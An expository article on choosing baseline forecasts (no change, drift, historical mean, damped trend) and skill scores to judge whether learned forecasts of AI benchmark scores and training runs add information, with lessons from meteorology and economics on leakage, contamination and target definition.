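# Baselines for judging whether learned forecasts of AI capabilities add information

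## What a baseline forecast is and what it means to add information

A baseline forecast is a prediction from a simple rule, such as "the next value will equal the last one", with little or nothing fitted to data. Someone who builds a more elaborate forecaster can compare its errors with the baseline's to see how much smaller they are. If they are no smaller, the extra work has not improved the forecast. Meteorologists have argued about such comparisons since the 1880s, and researchers who forecast the abilities and behaviour of AI systems now make the same comparisons with the same formula.

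Forecasts about AI systems have several kinds of target. One is the best score that any system will reach by a later date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Another is the rest of an unfinished training run. A developer watches the start of a model's error or reward curve and wants to know where it will end, since stopping a hopeless run early saves computing time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real runs for this purpose and showed forecasters the first fifth of each. A third target is a score that nobody has measured, such as an existing model's result on a test its developer never ran. The narrowest target is a single answer, such as whether a given model will solve a particular problem or refuse a particular request.

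Forecasters still have something to predict when a model is fixed, because the material it works on changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) grouped test questions by date and tried to predict a fixed model's accuracy on the next month's or year's questions from its accuracy on earlier ones.

Here, a learned predictor is any forecaster with parameters fitted to data, from a regression with two coefficients to a large language model. The forecast origin is the date or point after which the forecaster may see no data, and the lead time is the gap between the origin and the point being forecast. The information set is everything the forecaster may use at the origin. In the training-run study, the origin is at 20% of a run's planned budget and the forecaster must predict the curve at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100%, so lead times range from 10% to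 80% of the budget. For a loss curve (the record of a model's error during training), the information set contains ten averages of the curve so far, the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code.

A language model also draws on what it learned in pretraining, which nobody can list in full. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore requires that predictions depend only on information available before the decision time, and that builders of forecasting benchmarks check them for contamination from pretraining.

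### The skill score and the choice of reference

Let E be the average error of a forecast and E₀ the average error of the baseline on the same cases. The skill score is

S = 1 − E/E₀.

If a learned predictor misses by 8 points on average and the baseline misses by 10, then S = 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so the predictor's average error is a fifth smaller than the baseline's. A perfect forecast has S = 1, and one exactly as accurate as the baseline has S = 0. S has no lower limit, and falls to −1 when the forecast has twice the baseline's error and −2 when it has three times.

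Zhao and colleagues take the score from weather forecasting and cite a 1988 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Their baseline is the no-change forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Because S is based on a ratio, they can average it over runs whose curves have different units, which they couldn't do with raw errors. If the value never changes after the forecast origin, the no-change forecast has no error, so E₀ is zero and S is undefined. They therefore score only the 133 of their 150 reinforcement-learning runs whose logged series changes after the observed part. When E₀ is small but not zero, even a tiny forecast error can produce a very negative score.

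Forecasts need to be compared with a reference because a high percentage correct, though easy to understand, doesn't show that they beat a simple rule. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) details the standard example from meteorology. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, each amounting to "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, without any study of the weather. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so this constant rule would have made 51 mistakes. Finley made 95, so his skill against the rule was 1 − 95/51, or about −0.86.

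H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that a weather forecast has value only if it is more successful than what anyone could predict from well-known facts about the local climate. The same applies to predictions about single inputs. If a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly, a predictor that is 95% accurate about which ones it gets right may have learned only to say "correct" every time.

Meteorologists usually choose between two references. Persistence is the no-change forecast, and climatology is the long-term average for the place and season. For other series, the counterpart of climatology is the historical-mean forecast, which predicts the average of all past values. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists, counts both persistence and climatology as unskilled forecasts. It defines skill as accuracy relative to one of them, so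 that forecasters get no credit for weather that is easy to predict. Which reference is harder to beat depends on the lead time. According to Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique*, persistence is hard to beat over minutes to hours, and forecasters more often show skill over hours to a few days.

The choice of reference matters because a weak one inflates the score. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should serve as the reference. He complains that forecasters had ignored a result some thirty years old, that a suitable mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone. A small calculation shows the size of the effect. JWGFVR lists ten daily temperature forecasts with the observed values and assumes a long-term mean of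 14 °C. If the days are consecutive, nine of them have a previous day to compare with, and the forecasts' mean absolute error on those nine days is 2.4 °C.

| Baseline | Mean absolute error of the baseline (°C) | Skill of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term mean of 14 °C | 4.8 | 0.49 |
| Previous day's temperature | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Halfway between the two | 3.7 | 0.33 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so the fall from 0.49 to 0.33 comes entirely from using a better baseline, which takes very little work to produce. Nine days are far too few to judge a forecaster.

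The gap can be just as large for AI systems. Thomas and colleagues found that, at yearly resolution, repeating the latest score had roughly a third less error than averaging all past scores, which is the usual practice when people quote one number for a benchmark. A learned predictor with a quarter less error than the historical mean would look useful in a paper that reported only that comparison, but on the same data it would have more error than repeating last year's score.

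A high correlation between forecasts and outcomes also needs caution, because forecasts can correlate strongly with outcomes and still have large errors. For the ten temperature forecasts, the correlation is 0.914. Adding 10 °C to every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the mean absolute error from 2.8 °C to 10.8 °C. Correlation is especially misleading for series with a trend, because any two quantities that both rise year after year will correlate strongly. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 50 to 60 to 70 to 80, and the forecasts for the last three values were 80, 90 and 100. These forecasts correlate perfectly with the outcomes, but each is 20 points too high. The no-change forecast is 10 points too low each time, so its error is half as large.

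### Three meanings of "adds information"

People who say that a forecast adds information may mean that its error, as issued, is lower than the baseline's. They may instead mean that combining the forecast with the baseline gives a lower error than the baseline alone, or that the forecast beats a simple method that had the same inputs. The term "incremental skill" refers to this last kind of improvement. One of these claims can be true of a forecast when another is false, as an example with four cases shows.

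Four benchmark scores are all 50 at the forecast origin. By the target date, two have risen to 52 and two have fallen to 48, so the true changes are +2, +2, −2 and −2. A learned predictor had forecast changes of +5, +5, −5 and −5, so it is off by 3 points each time. The no-change forecast is off by 2 points each time, which gives S = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Without adjustment, the predictor's forecasts are less accurate than assuming no change.

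Yet the predictor got every direction right and overshot by the same factor each time. Multiplying its changes by 0.4 gives +2, +2, −2 and −2, which match the actual changes exactly. Shrinking the changes this way is the same as mixing the forecast with the no-change baseline. For example, putting 40% of the weight on the predictor's 55 and 60% on the baseline's 50 gives 52. So the predictor adds nothing by the first standard and a great deal by the second. If the weight is free, any forecast that beats the baseline by the first standard also adds information by the second, because the mixture can give it all the weight.

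The weight of 0.4 was chosen by looking at the outcomes. A real forecaster has to estimate the weight from cases before the forecast origin and apply it to later cases, where it won't fit as neatly. Until someone has done that, saying that a forecast would help after rescaling describes only its potential.

Murphy's work on skill scores makes this exact for squared errors. Take the average of the outcomes as the baseline. Write r for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, k for the spread (standard deviation) of the forecasts divided by the spread of the outcomes, and b for the average error, sign included, divided by the spread of the outcomes. In the form that the documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, attributes to Murphy, the skill score is then

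S = r² − (r − k)² − b².

The second term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. In the four-case example, r is 1, k is 5/2 and b is 0, so S = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. The squared errors, 9 for the predictor and 4 for no change, give the same score. It is lower than −0.5 because squaring gives larger errors more weight. Rescaling can remove both penalties, leaving r².

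That is why Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, say that a squared correlation measures potential skill and should not be treated as actual skill. They studied a working weather model's forecasts of anomalies, or departures from the long-term average, one to ten days ahead. Beyond about four days, actual skill was considerably below potential skill. The main reason was that the model kept forecasting distinct weather features at lead times where it could no longer predict them, which is the same fault as in the predictor that said 5 when the answer was 2.

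The same is true of Finley's tornado forecasts. According to Murphy, a tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. Finley could clearly tell dangerous days from safe ones to some extent, but a yes or no expressed this poorly. Forecasts can be scored by adding up the squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a tornado as 1 and no tornado as 0, so a lower total is better. Finley's original forecasts total 95, "never" totals 51, and a constant probability of 1.8%, the overall frequency, totals 50.1. If he had instead announced probabilities of 28% and 0.9%, his total would have been 43.0, a skill of 0.14 against the best constant. This estimate is optimistic because the percentages come from the same season they are scored on, but it is positive, whereas the original forecasts had a skill of −0.86 against "never".

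None of this settles whether the elaborate method was necessary. Suppose each of the four benchmark scores had also moved by the same amount in the previous period, up 2 for the two that then rose and down 2 for the two that then fell. A rule that repeats the last change would have been right every time. The learned predictor, suitably shrunk, would be right every time too, but it would have no incremental skill, because the answer was available from its inputs without any learning. Beating a simple method doesn't guarantee that a predictor adds information either, because the simple method may be bad. A poor regression on the same inputs might miss by 4 points on average. The unshrunk predictor, which misses by 3, would beat that regression but still lose to the no-change forecast, which misses by 2.

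Meteorologists have built baselines for this comparison. *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997) presents a statistical formula for forecasting El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, from persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology. Knaff and Landsea chose these inputs so that no one could claim the formula reflected an understanding of the physics. If a model of the ocean and atmosphere cannot beat the formula, there is little reason to credit the physics for the model's accuracy.

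The training-run study shows how much the third standard can shrink a result. On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, has a skill of 0.66 against the no-change forecast, which means its error is 0.34 of that baseline's. LC-PFN, a network that extends learning curves using only the curve, has a skill of 0.62, so its error is 0.38 of the baseline's. The language model's error is therefore only about a tenth lower than LC-PFN's. The cause of that improvement is unclear, because Zhao and colleagues also gave the language model the settings, the description and the code. Testing whether the gain came from these extra inputs or from the way the language model used them would require giving the same settings to a simple method.

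## Fixing the target, the permitted information and the test data

Before computing a baseline, evaluators must decide exactly which quantity is being forecast, what information each forecaster may use and which cases will test the forecasts. If they leave these choices open until the results are in, the skill score can change even though the forecasts stay the same.

### The target

A benchmark's history can be a list of each new model's score or a list of the best score so far. Suppose five models come out in turn and score 40, 55, 48, 60 and 52. The record after each release is 40, 55, 55, 60 and 60. The no-change forecast misses the next model's score by 15, 7, 12 and 8 points, or 10.5 on average. It misses the next record by 15, 0, 5 and 0 points, or 5 on average. A learned predictor that misses the record by 7 points on average therefore has a skill of 1 − 7/5, or −0.4. Someone who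 mistakenly used the baseline's error on individual models would report 1 − 7/10.5, or 0.33.

A record cannot fall, so a no-change forecast of it is either right or too low, and any forecast below the current record is certain to be wrong. This makes the historical mean especially easy to beat, because the average of past records is below the current one once the record has risen. Records also depend on how many systems people test. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the highest of twenty will tend to exceed the highest of five, even when all the models are equally able.

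The target of a forecast also depends on the rules for which results count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a benchmark of open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It lists every problem that anyone has since solved, with or without AI, but its chart counts only solutions from official runs, in which each model gets one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours. A forecast of "the number solved by December" could refer to either count.

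Most benchmark scores also have a ceiling of 100%. A straight line through scores of 70, 80 and 90 reaches 110 two steps later. Capping forecasts at 100 solves this, but the cap has to apply to every forecaster. Otherwise a learned predictor with a built-in ceiling can beat a straight line just by avoiding impossible scores.

The unit of error also matters near the ceiling. Rises from 90% to 95% and from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the first halves the number of mistakes and the second removes a tenth of them. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the rises are 0.75 and 0.20. Either unit is defensible, but a forecaster who chooses after seeing the errors can pick the one that makes the forecast look better. Log-odds also need a rule for scores of exactly 100%, where they are infinite.

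Sometimes a benchmark changes between the forecast and the outcome. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which form Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

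Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. An April prediction that the best score would be higher by July could therefore have been right even if no new model had appeared. Epoch has scored a selection of older models on the new version, so a forecaster can take the starting value and the outcome from the same set of problems. But those new scores didn't exist in April, so a test that supplies them for a forecast dated April uses information nobody could have had then.

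The testing software can have an even larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles in unfamiliar environments, and a harness is the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

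Many people compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise is 55 points, and the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise come from the change of harness. Suppose a learned predictor had forecast 65% and a no-change baseline had forecast 7.8%. Their errors would be 2.3 and 54.9 points against the Standard score, giving a skill of 0.96, but 34.9 and 92.1 points against the Provider Adapter score, giving a skill of 0.62.

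Forecasters had some warning of this. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump in Sol's score from retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations. The target "the top ARC-AGI-3 score" is still ambiguous because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

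### The permitted information

In the training-run study, the language model's lead might have come from its extra inputs, so a fair comparison also needs a simple method that uses the same inputs.

In *WHATIF-BENCH*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale. They took 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, then imposed formulas that tie each series to covariates, the input variables that influence it. In the traffic simulator, for example, queue length depends on the minimum gap between vehicles. An event multiplies one or more covariates by a factor for 32 to 512 time steps, which changes the series.

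The forecaster receives a history with such events, along with the future values of the covariates, and must predict the series through one more event. The covariates either repeat the values of a past event (a Replay future) or go beyond anything in the history (a Novel future). The 37,665 tasks vary in the number and length of events, the number of covariates and the length of the history.

The main reference is the no-change forecast, which ignores the covariates. A linear regression from the covariates to the series has a skill of 49.0% relative to that forecast on Replay futures and −6.7% on Novel ones. Much of the drop is probably because many of the imposed relationships are curved, and a straight line that fits the observed range can be far off outside it. Ashok and colleagues also scored every forecaster against the linear regression.

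| Forecaster | Skill against no change | Skill against linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, at high effort | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| TimesFM-3, pretrained on many series | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Chronos-2, pretrained on many series | 50.8% | 32.2% |
| XGBoost, decision trees fitted to each task | 42.9% | 21.9% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 0% |
| No change | 0% | −35.5% |

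The order is the same in both columns, but the gains are much smaller in the second. If the no-change error is set to 100, the regression's error is about 74 and Claude's is about 28. The covariates and a straight line account for the drop from 100 to 74, so only the further drop to about 28 is evidence for the more elaborate model.

The choice of reference also affects how well the models seem to handle new situations. Against the no-change forecast, every model has much less skill on Novel futures than on Replay ones. Against linear regression, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 do about as well on Novel futures as on Replay ones, or better, because the regression itself gets so much worse. Claude does worse on Novel futures than on Replay ones against both references.

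Ashok and colleagues prefer the no-change forecast as their main reference because it gives the same forecast for both futures of a shared history. The regression's skill varies too much for that purpose; on traffic data it is 65.3% for Replay and −26.5% for Novel. The no-change forecast is therefore a good reference for comparing one kind of future with another. The regression is the better reference for deciding whether a large model was worth using, so a report needs a figure for each comparison.

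A baseline should get the same inputs as the learned predictor, but it should be chosen without using the test results. Ashok and colleagues tried 34 variants of their regression methods and kept those that scored best on the test set, which raised XGBoost from 42.9% to 51.6%. They say these tuned versions are not valid baselines because nobody could have chosen them at the forecast origin. The tuned versions are still useful as a demanding check. Claude and TimesFM-3 beat the tuned XGBoost, while Chronos-2 falls slightly behind it. Tuning a learned predictor on the test set is worse, because the error then favours the claim that learned forecasts add information.

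Both the words and the numbers in its input can prompt a language model to use outside knowledge. Ashok and colleagues therefore replaced the variable names with labels such as "covariate_1", so that a model couldn't use what it had read about traffic or water pipes. Someone forecasting benchmark scores could likewise hide the names of models and tests, although a distinctive run of scores might still identify them.

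Inputs also differ in whether anyone knows their future values. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a model that takes both kinds, such as shop visits, which are known only up to the forecast origin, and planned promotions, which the shop knows in advance. Next year's training compute is usually more like the shop visits. Supplying its actual value turns the task into predicting the score for a given amount of compute. That can be useful, but the error then doesn't reflect the difficulty of forecasting compute.

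### Origins and splits

Leakage occurs when a forecaster receives information from after the origin (the date the forecast is made) or from near-copies of the test cases. The usual protection for a time series is to test from rolling origins. The tester picks a date, lets every forecaster use only the data up to that date, records the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats. At each origin, everything estimated from data, even the constants that rescale the series, has to be estimated from earlier data only.

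With a single forecast origin, one unusual event can decide the whole comparison. Rolling origins spread that risk, but when their forecasts overlap, they provide less evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) evaluated forecasts of carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic zones from 361 daily origins. Each forecast covered 96 hours, so consecutive forecasts shared 72 of them. AI series are far shorter. Three years of quarterly scores allow eight forecasts one year ahead, and no more than two of these cover separate periods.

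A date cutoff alone doesn't keep near-copies of the training data out of the test data. A single model often appears several times on a leaderboard, at different effort settings or in slightly modified versions. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores 72.5% on WhatIf-Bench at high effort and 70.3% at medium effort. If one of these scores is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a predictor can come within about 2 points by copying the score it has seen, and it would look as if it had learned what makes models good at the task.

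All versions of one model should therefore go on the same side of the split. So should training runs from the same experiment, which matters for collections such as the one Zhao and colleagues assembled. Someone training a new forecaster on WhatIf-Bench would have to split by the underlying series, because thousands of tasks reuse the same 100 series. An exception is reasonable when the forecaster will have another version's score in use, for instance when a developer wants to know how a model will do at a new effort setting. Copying that score then becomes one of the baselines.

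### Data from after a model's release

A pretrained forecaster may already have been trained on the test data. This concern applies to both language models and time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. One remedy is to test them only on observations from after their release. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tests thirteen forecasters this way: four classical methods, three models trained on each data set and six pretrained models.

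The forecast origin was 1 January 2026 for all seven groups of series. Lead times reached 48 hours for hourly data, 14 days for daily data, 13 weeks for weekly data and 8 months for monthly data. A seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. The errors below are absolute errors divided by that forecast's average error on the data before the origin.

| Series (number) | Best classical method | Best method trained on the data set | Best pretrained model |
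|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily (500) | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly (500) | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly (500) | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly (300) | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly (379) | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly (46) | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily (29) | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

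Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five wins for the pretrained models. On electricity, the classical Theta method came first, but its lead over the best pretrained models was too small to be statistically clear. The size of the wins again depends on the baseline. On air quality, the best pretrained model had 12.6% less error than the best classical method, but only about 1% less than N-BEATS, a network trained on that data.

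On daily exchange rates, a statistical test found no difference among the thirteen forecasters, including the seasonal naive one. With only 29 series, the test could have missed a small difference. The seasonal naive forecast is also an odd baseline for these series, because it uses a seven-step season for daily data and so repeats the last seven values in order. The plain no-change forecast was not among the thirteen.

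The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views. The developers of the TimesFM models say they pretrained them mostly on Wikipedia page views, up to late 2023. To see whether pretraining on page views mattered, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. Because all six forecast the same series, a series that is hard for all of them doesn't affect the comparison.

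On Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than the Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places better on all other series. The effect is modest, since TimesFM's advantage is larger on a random Wikipedia series than on a random non-Wikipedia series only a little over 56% of the time. It is also an association, and it rests on one well-documented training corpus.

The hold-out also has a flaw. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model came out before 1 January 2026, but Jain and Sen announced TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, so its training data could include part of the test period. The study's other TimesFM model, version 2.5, dates from September 2025 and doesn't have this problem. It has 25% less error than the best classical method on daily Wikipedia views and 27% less on weekly ones, so those wins don't depend on TimesFM-3. Version 2.5 also ranks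 ahead of Chronos-2 on both, and behind it on weather, air quality and electricity. These rankings fit the familiarity explanation, but the figure of 0.53 needs recalculating without TimesFM-3.

Familiarity with a domain helps in forecasting that domain, but it is a mistake to expect the same gain elsewhere. A language model trained on years of leaderboards may forecast next year's scores on well-known benchmarks well but be much less useful for a new kind of test. Epoch AI's Erdős problems pose a similar difficulty. As of 29 October 2026, every evaluated model had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the solutions, so no model should have been able to copy a solution from its training data, though that data could have included a great deal about the problem.

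Using only data from after the models' release also leaves little to test on. Nicolaysen's 361 origins were all in 2025, when contamination was possible, and the pretrained models' average percentage error was 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than the baselines'. Only 14 origins came after all the models had been released. The advantage there was similar, at 0.73 to 1.33 points, but Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that a test with 14 origins could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 3 points, so the verdict was "not determined".

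### What to write down before looking at outcomes

Nicolaysen fixed the design, the analysis code and the rule for reaching a verdict before running any pretrained model on the real data, and kept a dated log of twelve departures from the plan. A comparison of AI forecasts needs a similar record, with at least these entries:

- The exact target: a named model's score, the next model's score or the record, and who is eligible to set a record.
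- The benchmark version, harness, effort setting, number of attempts and budget, with a rule for what happens if any of them changes before the target date.
- The unit of error, and how to treat forecasts above 100%.
- The forecast origins and lead times.
- Every input that each forecaster receives and the date on which it became available. If a forecaster gets future values of an input, the record should say so.
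- The version, release date and stated training cutoff of each pretrained model, and whatever its developer has disclosed about the training data.
- Which models, runs or series count as related and must stay on the same side of the split.
- The baselines and their settings, including at least one simple method with the same inputs as the learned predictor, and the data that may be used for tuning.
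- Rules for excluding cases. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had to add one after a single almost constant series raised the average error of two models about a millionfold.
- What happens when a forecaster gives no usable answer. Ashok and colleagues substituted the no-change forecast after ten failed attempts, while Nicolaysen's rule was to drop that origin for every forecaster in the comparison.
- The main comparison, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect, and the verdict if the observed difference is smaller.

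## Building no-change, trend and historical-mean baselines

Once evaluators have settled the target and the permitted inputs, they can calculate the simplest baselines by hand. The values observed up to the forecast origin are y₁, y₂, …, y_T, and the lead time is h steps.

| Baseline | Forecast h steps ahead | Process for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| No change | y_T | Random walk without drift |
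| Drift | y_T + h(y_T − y₁)/(T − 1) | Random walk with drift |
| Historical mean | Average of y₁, …, y_T | Independent draws around a fixed level |
| Damped trend | y_T + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b | Changes that shrink on average by a factor φ at each step |

"Best" here means having the smallest expected squared error, apart from the error in estimating a trend or an average from limited data.

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a shock that nobody can predict from the past. If the shocks average zero, the expected value at any lead time is the last observed value. After h steps, h shocks have accumulated, so if each has variance σ², the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of hσ².

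A random walk with drift adds a constant μ at every step, plus noise with variance σ². The no-change forecast omits μ, so its expected squared error h steps ahead is hσ² + h²μ². The drift forecast estimates μ from n past changes, which gives an expected squared error of hσ² + h²σ²/n. The drift forecast is therefore more accurate only when |μ| is larger than σ/√n, the standard error of the estimate. With a short or noisy history, the no-change forecast can be more accurate even though the trend is real.

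The average past change depends only on the first and last values. The series 50, 53, 51, 59 has changes of +3, −2 and +8, which average 3, the same as (59 − 50)/3. An unusual value at either end therefore affects the drift forecast, as does the choice of starting point.

For independent draws around a fixed level with variance s², the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 2s², because the last value has its own random deviation. The average of n past values has a lower error, s²(1 + 1/n), when n is above 1. Many series have a stable mean but some correlation between consecutive values. If that correlation is ρ and the mean is known, the no-change error one step ahead is 2(1 − ρ)s², so no change beats the mean when ρ is above 0.5.

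If the correlation also decays by the factor ρ at each step, the best forecast h steps ahead is the mean plus ρ^h times the last value's deviation from the mean. This forecast mixes persistence and climatology, like the one Murphy complained that forecasters had ignored.

Average signed error, or bias, is a poor guide to which baseline to use. The errors of one-step-ahead no-change forecasts are the successive changes in the series, so their average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of forecasts. Over a long test, this is tiny. Lunsford and West (2023), in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, simulated 1,000 samples of a series with a stable mean and a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring values. The no-change forecast had less bias than a suitable statistical model in 73% to 95% of samples, depending on the lead time and how they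 estimated the model. Its root mean squared error was never lower than the model's. On US growth in output per person, the no-change forecast had less bias in 22 of 24 comparisons and less squared error in one.

The damped trend suits a series whose growth is slowing. Suppose each change is φ times the previous change, plus a shock. If the latest change was b, the expected next changes are φb, φ²b and so on. Their sum approaches bφ/(1 − φ). For a score of 80 that has just risen by 5, with φ = 0.8, the forecasts are 84, 87.2 and 89.8, and they never pass 100. Setting φ = 0 gives the no-change forecast, and φ = 1 repeats the latest change indefinitely. In practice b is usually a smoothed average of recent changes, and the evaluator has to choose φ from data before the forecast origin.

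### Growing and bounded quantities

A straight-line trend fits poorly when a quantity grows by a roughly constant percentage. A series of 10, 20 and 40 has an average change of 15, so drift gives 55 for the next value. On a log scale, each step adds ln 2, so drift gives 80. Epoch AI takes logs for this reason when it studies METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

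If errors on the log scale are symmetric, converting a log forecast back to the original units gives the median outcome rather than the mean. The median is the right forecast when scoring by absolute error, and the mean is right for squared error. When the log errors are normal with variance v, the mean is e^(v/2) times the median, so with v = 0.25 it is 13% higher.

Scores with a floor and a ceiling need log-odds instead. A reason for this choice comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model with capability C scores

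1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. The log-odds of this score are α(C − D). If capability rises by the same amount every year, so do the log-odds, while the score itself follows an S-shaped curve.

A straight line through the earlier scores of 70, 80 and 90 goes past 100%. Their log-odds are 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, which rise by 0.67 on average. Adding this drift to the last value and converting back gives a score of 94.6, and adding it again gives 97.2. Because α differs between benchmarks, the drift has to come from the benchmark being forecast, or from the index together with that benchmark's α and D.

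The limits on benchmark scores aren't always 0% and 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on a four-option test, as Ho and colleagues point out, and errors in the questions can keep the best models below 100%. To account for guessing on the four-option test, an evaluator can apply log-odds to (p − 0.25)/0.75, where p is the fraction of correct answers. This adjustment still helps little on a benchmark where every model so far has scored close to the floor, because there is almost no trend to continue.

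### Exchange rates, oil prices and share returns

The no-change forecast, or random walk, became a standard test in international economics after *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) checked whether economic models could predict exchange rates outside the data used to fit them. The paper covered the dollar against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted group of currencies. No model did better than a random walk at lead times of one to twelve months.

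A companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), describes the three economic models in the test. All three related exchange rates to differences between countries in money supply, output and interest rates. Two also allowed for prices that adjust slowly, and one of those added the trade balance. Meese and Rogoff refitted the models as the forecast date moved forward and gave them the actual future values of their inputs, which no real forecaster would have had. The models still failed to beat the no-change forecast, so they can't have failed because money supplies or interest rates were hard to predict.

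Poor estimates of the coefficients might instead explain the models' failure. In the companion chapter, Meese and Rogoff set the coefficients to a wide range of values taken from economic theory and earlier research, and the models again did poorly up to twelve months ahead, although the random walk's advantage shrank as the lead time approached a year. In a separate analysis of the dollar–mark rate, shocks to the exchange rate itself accounted for 79% to 94% of the forecast error variance one month ahead but 48% to 60% three years ahead, depending on the order in which they entered the variables. The other variables may therefore contain more useful information at long lead times.

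In their follow-up, *Was it Real?*, Meese and Rogoff used a test that stays valid when long forecasts overlap. They found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years than in the periods they had studied before.

The no-change forecast requires a choice when the target is an average. Someone forecasting next month's average oil price can repeat either this month's average or the price on its last day. If daily prices follow a random walk, the last price includes every shock so far, while the monthly average is partly out of date. For months of 21 trading days, repeating the monthly average gives an expected squared error of 14.0 times the variance of a daily price change, compared with 7.5 times for repeating the last price. A model that had learned only to copy the last price would therefore have a squared-error skill of 0.46 against the monthly-average baseline.

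A no-change forecast can use the last period's average or its final value, and the choice affects how leading models of crude oil prices compare. These models forecast from the past values of several economic variables. An earlier evaluation used the average price as its no-change forecast. Against the end-of-period price, which is a stronger baseline, the models are not significantly more accurate at lead times under a year. Using the average price also distorts the Diebold–Mariano test, a common test for a difference in accuracy, enough to affect conclusions up to 18 months ahead. The same problem applies to forecasts of a quarterly average of AI benchmark scores, where the latest score may be harder to beat than the last quarter's average.

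Researchers who forecast the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on a safe asset, use the average of all past premiums as their baseline. This historical mean is close to a drift forecast of log share prices, since returns are mostly changes in price.

*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2008) re-examined variables that economists had proposed as predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates. Most regressions on these variables predicted poorly out of sample and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time. The relationships also seemed unstable, so coefficients estimated in one period were unreliable in the next.

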